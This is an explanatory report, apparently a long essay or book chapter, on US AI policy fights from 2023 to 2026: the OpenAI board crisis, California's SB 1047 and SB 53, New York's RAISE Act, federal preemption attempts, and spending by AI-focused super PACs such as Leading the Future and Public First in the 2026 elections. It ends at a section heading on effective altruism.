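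The board dispute may have hastened these departures, but it can't explain them all. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a big new idea that suited a new company. Campbell described a longer shift from research to products. Leaving quietly proves little either way, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. (OpenAI dropped the threat once it became public.)

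### Can a nonprofit control an AI company?

According to California Insider, Altman has said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. The directors legally controlled the company, but they couldn't make researchers stay or make Microsoft keep supplying computing power. Any board in that position can dismiss a chief executive only if enough of the staff and investors accept it, and those people usually own shares that lose value if the company slows down.

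In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a more conventional company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors. At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its duty. Neither point addresses the nonprofit's problem in 2023, which was that it lacked loyal staff and a supplier of computing power that would stand by it.

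Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same difficulty, because the company's engineers own shares even though the trustees don't. If the directors chosen by the trust tried to halt a profitable model, employees could threaten to leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff did.

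## How fights over AI laws turned the camps into lobbies

OpenAI's staff and investors defeated its directors in 2023 by threatening to leave, a tactic that couldn't have stopped a law. Less than three months after Altman's return, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Over the following months, safety groups lobbied legislators for the bill and accelerationist investors lobbied against it. Both found allies who cared little about either philosophy.

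### California's SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test the model for its ability to cause a disaster, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The bill defined a disaster as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

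The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* names three sponsoring groups. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing biased algorithms in the courts, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Unions supported it too, and so did more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). (The newspaper's editorial board also backed the bill.)

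OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against an early version or belonged to a trade group that did. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient, had also funded the Center for AI Safety. California makes companies report their total lobbying costs and the bills they lobbied on, but not the cost for each bill, so nobody can say exactly what either side spent on SB 1047.

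Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The original bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse wouldn't qualify. The journalist Garrison Lovely showed in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had similarly exaggerated when it said developers must prove that their models couldn't possibly be used for harm. The bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty.

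Supporters also had a conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing and might have gained from compulsory audits. He announced in July 2024 that he would give up his shares.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They complained that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation and deepfakes, according to Roll Call. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), then wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a law. They cited testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist in the AI ethics camp who thinks the industry exaggerates what its systems can do. They also feared regulatory capture, because if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would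 have the most influence over the regulator.

### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk stood

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would not support the bill without substantial changes. It objected most to letting the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like, and that officials might write bad practices into law. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own plans and face penalties for lying about them. It also wanted developers to share the liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

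Legislators accepted many of these requests. They dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. It never formally endorsed the bill.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose his bill. OpenAI said it shared his aim but thought national security was a matter for the federal government and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but doubted Congress would act in time. The companies disagreed partly about what Congress would do, and Anthropic's forecast has held up better so far.

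Elon Musk's company xAI was training models large enough for the bill to affect it. Musk still said California should probably pass the bill, though he called the decision a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost rather than their use. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, while a large one doing harmless work would face strict rules. Investors had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill covered too much. Wiener replied that the governor thought it both too weak and too strong. Earlier that month, Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark suggests that lobbying mattered, but doesn't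 show which side's lobbying did.

### "Little Tech" and the turn to Trump

Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the defender of "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. It argued that the fixed costs of regulation fall hardest on small companies. If a rule requires $2 million of legal work and testing, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million to spend loses a fifth of its budget. Large firms may therefore welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

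SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million, which seemed to avoid this problem. But Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that many start-ups, including some it had funded, had raised well over that sum to train models. It also pointed out that the rules could apply to people who modified a large model cheaply. And since the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, the bill would soon cover many more models.

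The complaint about cheap modifications was fair, and legislators added a $10 million minimum for them in August. The rest of the argument is weaker. A company that raises $100 million doesn't usually spend it all on training one model, and one that does can afford legal advice. Growth in computing power wouldn't bring cheap models under the law, because a model had to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds.

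A better version of the argument concerns the many start-ups that never train a large model but build on ones that Meta and others let anyone download. If fear of liability had stopped Meta from releasing its models, those start-ups would have suffered even though the law didn't apply to them, but nobody knows whether Meta would have stopped.

The firm's finances complicate its claim to speak for small companies. It told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, but Transformer noted that the firm and Y Combinator also owned part of OpenAI. The largest companies mostly fought the law rather than welcoming it as protection from start-ups. The venture capital trade body NVCA (2024) also opposed it.

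The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda" on 5 July 2024, calling bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Eleven days later they announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump. Andreessen had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Horowitz had written in December 2023 that the firm would judge politicians only on their positions on technology.

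They had three main complaints about President Biden. His regulators had taken many cryptocurrency companies to court, and Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $7 billion for crypto funds. His 2023 executive order, which the Republican platform promised to repeal, made developers of the largest AI models report safety tests to the government. He also proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the incomes of people worth over $100 million, counting gains on shares they hadn't sold. A founder whose shares gained $200 million might owe $50 million without having received any cash, although people whose wealth was mostly in assets that were hard to sell could postpone payment.

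AI policy alone doesn't explain the founders' support for Trump. Leading Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Horowitz also told his staff in October that he would donate to support Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, whom he had known for years. But backing Trump gave the firm allies in the new administration, which mattered once the dispute over state laws moved to Washington.

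### The attempts to block state laws

Companies that had called for federal rules in place of state ones could use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to block the state rules without federal ones replacing them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government on safety. This was much less than the federal regulation it had told Wiener it supported.

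In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but each part must affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban. Safety groups, state officials and many conservatives opposed it. So did Dario Amodei, who called it too blunt and asked Congress to require companies to disclose their safety practices.

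Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban, then rejected it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis against. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed and he had nothing left to gain by defending it.

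By November, Republicans were looking for another bill to carry the ban, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to use the annual defence bill but failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money.

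Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, but an executive order can't cancel one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested each federal attempt to block state AI laws since Trump's order, was still making this argument in late November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. The order can still discourage legislators who fear a lawsuit or need federal money. But six months after Trump signed it, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

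On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

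Obernolte returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). But they hadn't agreed on how, and Trump remained opposed (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

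### The bills that passed

Two of the laws that preemption would threaten are successors to SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047 and whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The group recommended making companies more open about their safety practices, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that idea. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

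New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its main sponsor in the state assembly was Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress an accelerationist super PAC later targeted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
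|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100 million to train a model | $500 million in yearly revenue | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

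Safety groups gave up the most. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and, in California, compulsory audits and liability rules as well. The companies accepted a legal duty to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the truth about both. California also protected employees who report dangers. Most leading developers already had such plans, so these duties added little burden. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law fully covers.

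California's SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic asked for in 2024, including the 15-day deadline. It is weaker in one respect, because it omits Anthropic's proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes. Safety groups could still reasonably prefer it to another veto, because a company that breaks a published promise now risks a penalty as well as bad press.

### Belief or commercial interest?

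| Fight | Main supporters | Main opponents | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups, unions, Musk | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Meta, eight House Democrats | Opponents had large AI investments; safety donors had funded a sponsor's parent group | Vetoed |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Cruz, large technology companies | Safety groups, states, Anthropic | $500 million fund offered to states that complied | Removed, 99 to 1 |
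| SB 53, 2025 | Safety groups, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, industry trade groups | Investors and Meta launched super PACs while it was pending | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety groups, Bores | Andreessen Horowitz, industry trade groups | A super PAC promised to spend against Bores | Signed after changes |
| Executive order, 2025 | Trump, David Sacks | States, privacy and safety groups | Threat to states' broadband grants | States kept legislating |
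| Federal bills, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Unions, consumer groups and many Democrats, against the June draft | Cost of audits for the largest developers | No agreement by September |

Most of these positions suited both the beliefs and the financial interests of the people who held them. Andreessen Horowitz distrusts regulators and owns companies that they might regulate. Safety groups think AI is dangerous, and their donors pay them to work on that danger. Cases in which beliefs and financial interests conflicted are more informative.

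More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, and some worked for companies that opposed the bill. Many owned shares that a strict law might have made less valuable, so their support is good evidence of sincere concern. Musk's support is weaker evidence. He had warned about AI for a decade and his own company would have had to comply, but he was also suing OpenAI, which the bill would have constrained.

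Anthropic's record is consistent with both commercial self-interest and concern for safety. It told Newsom that the amended bill would be a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and it already had a safety plan, so the law would mainly have forced its rivals to catch up. But a company that cared only about its costs would be unlikely to propose more liability for itself. A better test would be a rule that was expensive for Anthropic and cheap for its competitors, but none of these bills fit that description.

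OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because it preferred federal regulation. That fits poorly with its 2025 proposal that cooperation with the government should be voluntary. A wish to keep its costs down explains both positions more simply, though OpenAI may have changed its mind about what a Republican government would accept.

Preemption also put both camps at odds with some of their own principles. Accelerationists who feared central control wanted the federal government to overrule the states, while safety groups that would ideally like an international agreement defended each state's right to make its own rules. Each side seems to have preferred whichever level of government was more likely to give it the law it wanted.

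Lofgren and Eshoo fit neither explanation well. They were not accelerationists, and they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. They represented parts of Silicon Valley, so local jobs may have influenced them, but Eshoo was about to retire and had no further campaign to pay for. The reason they gave was that nobody yet knew how to test an AI model for catastrophic risk. Many safety researchers would have accepted that, but they mostly drew the opposite conclusion, that companies shouldn't release such models until somebody knew how to test them.

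## Election spending by both sides in 2026

In August 2025, while California's AI bill SB 53 was still before the legislature, investors who opposed such laws helped launch a fund to influence elections. People who wanted stronger rules started a rival network a few months later. By the election of 3 November 2026, super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The total comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by Molly White.

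### From a donor to an advertisement

A super PAC can accept unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates, but it can't give money to candidates or plan the advertisements with them. Each of the two AI networks has a lead super PAC that funds a Democratic arm and a Republican arm. The arms have names that don't mention AI, such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy, so voters who see their advertisements have no obvious reason to connect them with AI. Citation Needed's *Networks* sets out the structure and the sums disclosed by about July 2026.

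| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Linked 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Super PACs' disclosed income | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Super PACs' election spending | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

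Public First's committees seem to have spent more than twice what they raised because they report spending sooner than donations. A super PAC must report a large advertising purchase to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 48 hours, or 24 hours near an election, but it names its donors only in monthly or quarterly reports. Voters may therefore not learn who paid for an advertisement until weeks after they have voted.

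The original donors behind a super PAC's money sometimes stay undisclosed. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors, and if it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists only the nonprofit. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. About three-quarters of that money had no publicly named original donor.

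Spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. The filings show payments to these companies but not what the companies do with the money. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

### Leading the Future

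Three households supplied nearly all the money Leading the Future has disclosed, though it introduced itself as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and Sataua puts their totals by November 2026 at $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. These contributions total $75 million, or about 99% of the network's disclosed income in July. Smaller donors included the search company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

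The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filings showed $50.8 million at that point. The following April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed more than $140 million. The difference may consist of pledges and of money held by Build American AI, but outsiders can't check either.

Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Andreessen Horowitz also funded. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few critics of crypto and supported friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Both lost, which gave other politicians reason to wonder whether they would be next. Congress later passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins,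 a type of cryptocurrency.

In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that the crypto lobby's strategy can't work for AI, because Americans increasingly care about AI, whereas most voters never thought about crypto and politicians lost nothing by giving way on it. Piper, a journalist long involved in effective altruism, published the essay on 22 June, the day before the network's main target lost his primary. The argument might still be right, but that race is not good evidence for it.

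Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group favours a "broad, national, consistent framework" for regulation and isn't against state laws as such (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). He pointed out that the group supports New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First's party arms. The network supports stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to block state AI laws. Carson accepts that Congress could reasonably override those laws if it passed a comprehensive federal one. He and Vlasto therefore disagree less about preemption than one would expect from their advertising budgets, and mainly about how strict the federal law would have to be.

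In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4). Anthropic (2026) said it didn't "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. Reuters reported that the company would spend the money to back political candidates, and many other outlets assumed the same. That spring *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this use. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

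Anthropic's silence probably helped Public First, which looked as though it had a rich company behind its campaigns. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it stated that both gifts were only for educating the public and working on policy, and ruled out spending either on elections at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026).

The restriction only partly separates Anthropic's money from the elections. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) group must spend less than half its budget on campaigning for or against candidates. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections and stay within that limit. It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers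 to urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell viewers how to vote, it may count as education.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It credited a backlash against Leading the Future. Only $20 million of the total came from Anthropic. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have also given, but the group doesn't publish a list of donors, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from the safety donors who fund research. Filings of the Public First super PAC show that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

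The accelerationists' network has been more open about its donors. Both networks have a 501(c)(4) that can hide donors, but the public knows who paid for nearly all of Leading the Future's election spending and knows less about who paid for Public First's. A donor may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as working for a company that opposes regulation, but groups that want AI companies to be transparent have a weak case for keeping their own funders secret.

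### Other committees

Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Donald Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, planned to spend $100 million to support the president's AI policies. As a 501(c)(4), it must spend most of its money on activities other than election campaigns.

Meta set up its own committees, focused on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in a California committee, both inactive when the tracker recorded them. Two more, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, worked on races in Texas and Illinois. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by then, compared with $26.3 million for Leading the Future, though unspent money can still influence legislators who know about it.

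In April, Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a more traditional committee funded by its employees. Each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, and unlike a super PAC, the committee can donate directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would support both parties. Because of the cap, even 1,000 employees giving the maximum would raise only $5 million a year, a fifth of what Andreessen alone gave Leading the Future.

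### New York's 12th District

The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the primary for a safe Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act than the one that became law. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had just started backing him with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

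By the vote on 23 June, the safety side was spending far more than its opponents. Published totals differ, mainly because they cover different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes safety-minded super PACs outside the Public First network, while *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two main networks.

| Account | For Bores, $ million | Against Bores, $ million | Total, $ million |
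|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogelberg | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Sataua | about 15 | 8.1 | about 23 |
| Sledge | not given separately | not given separately | 21.3 |

Sataua and Sledge count the same two networks, so their figures should agree. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First. According to Citation Needed's records, Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats by July, including about $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. That leaves at most $14 million for Bores. Public First's share was therefore probably closer to $13 million than $15 million, unless later filings added to it.

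Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. Like Bores, he had campaigned on AI safety, and he promised to pursue much the same regulation.

Leading the Future could say that it had helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to Lasher, who also supported regulation. Public First had paid to support Bores, and he lost. It is hard to show that either group changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in total. Attacks by AI investors may have won Bores some votes, and the AI money spent on his side may have lost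 him others. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend such people. Bores lost after opponents spent $8 million attacking him and supporters spent considerably more helping him, so a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill could draw either lesson from his race.

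By late June the safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Transformer's tally, which Rogelberg cites. This contradicted Transformer's suggestion in the spring that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. More than two-thirds of the safety groups' money had gone to one losing candidate.

### The results in November

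The networks became more cautious after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly on competitive races, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash across its network. Critics of the industry told Sledge that it had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation.

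In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a related super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate, more than they spent on any other competitive seat. White's own article on the results puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

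The next table covers the closely fought races in which one of the two networks spent money, according to Sataua or White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money went on the candidates' primaries.

| Race | Network | Spent, $ million | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | 4.80 | Elect Graham (Republican) | Lost |
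| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | 0.59 | Elect Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | 0.51 | Elect Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | 0.26 | Re-elect Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | 0.86 | Elect Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | 0.96 | Elect Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
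| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | 0.60 | Defeat Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | 0.27 | Re-elect Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Leading the Future and its ally spent 96% of their money in these races backing losing candidates, and Public First spent about two-thirds of its money that way. Smaller groups had mixed results. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed the losing Republican in Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, who lost.

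Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats, according to WIRED findings reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs won all the races where their candidates were already certain to win.

White's overall figures combine crypto and AI money, so they are less useful for judging AI money alone. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million behind the losers. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. White also counts Colorado as a win for the industries' money, though Leading the Future probably didn't welcome the result.

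### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost in Illinois. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. One cannot tell from these records how many of the candidates would have won anyway. Suppose a network supports 18 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and two who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 92% of its candidates to win even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

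Fairshake claimed almost the same rate in 2026, with wins in 86 of 93 races. By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. A network can raise its win rate by spending small sums on incumbents, who may also be grateful for the help.

Spending in a safe seat can still matter, because the primary may be the only real contest. In March Leading the Future spent $500,000 or more on each of three Republicans, helping them win primaries in Texas and North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said this all but guaranteed "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". One of the three, Jessica Steinmann, already had Trump's endorsement, which probably mattered more than the advertisements. Another, Buckhout, lost in November,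 although Republicans had redrawn the district to favour their party.

A defeat is equally poor evidence that money failed. Super PACs often spend on candidates who are in trouble, and those candidates may lose even if the advertisements win votes. The national mood also favoured Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, which fits a general swing against Republicans better than voters rejecting either network's policies. Comparing Graham's vote in South Carolina with that of other Republicans on the same ballot would give a rough idea of whether the data-centre attack hurt her in particular, though candidates differ in many other ways.

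It is also unclear how many people based their vote on AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Data centres may have been an exception, because people could see them being built nearby and, in some places, vote on them directly.

### How the two sides explained it

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It did not mention its own losses in Florida and Alabama, or that much of its money came from people in the same industry. Leading the Future had judged itself against a longer-term goal. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt said in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which it can partly do by supporting incumbents who were never in danger of losing.

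Some of the people closest to Leading the Future had lost patience before the election. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On 1 October, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Within days, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

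Altman was speaking a month before the November election, so he couldn't have been judging the results. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from a network that headlines kept linking to it. But his description of the previous year was largely right. The spending had made Bores nationally known, encouraged the other side's donors and given candidates a new line of attack.

To judge whether Leading the Future influenced Congress, we will need to see how members vote on preemption and safety testing. Fairshake's greatest success was a law passed after the 2024 election, not the defeat of Sherrod Brown, which voters have since reversed. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the November vote, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

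## The charge that effective altruists secretly direct AI policy

Accelerationists accused effective altruists of secretly steering AI policy long before either side bought election advertisements. In 2023 the accusation concerned a few congressional aides paid by a foundation. By September 2026 senior US officials were attacking the whole movement on social media, and a memo circulating in the White House named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had built it.

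The accusers usually mix up four relationships. Two groups share funding if the same donor pays both, and they share a belief if both think, for example, that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They coordinate openly if they plan something together and put their names to it, as the sponsors of a bill do. Concealed direction means somebody tells others what to say or do and hides it. Only concealed direction would justify the word "secretly", and proving it takes evidence such as a private message giving instructions or an undisclosed payment for a particular statement. Shared funding makes such direction easier, but a donor can also fund people who already agree and give them no instructions.

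### Donor-funded fellows in Washington

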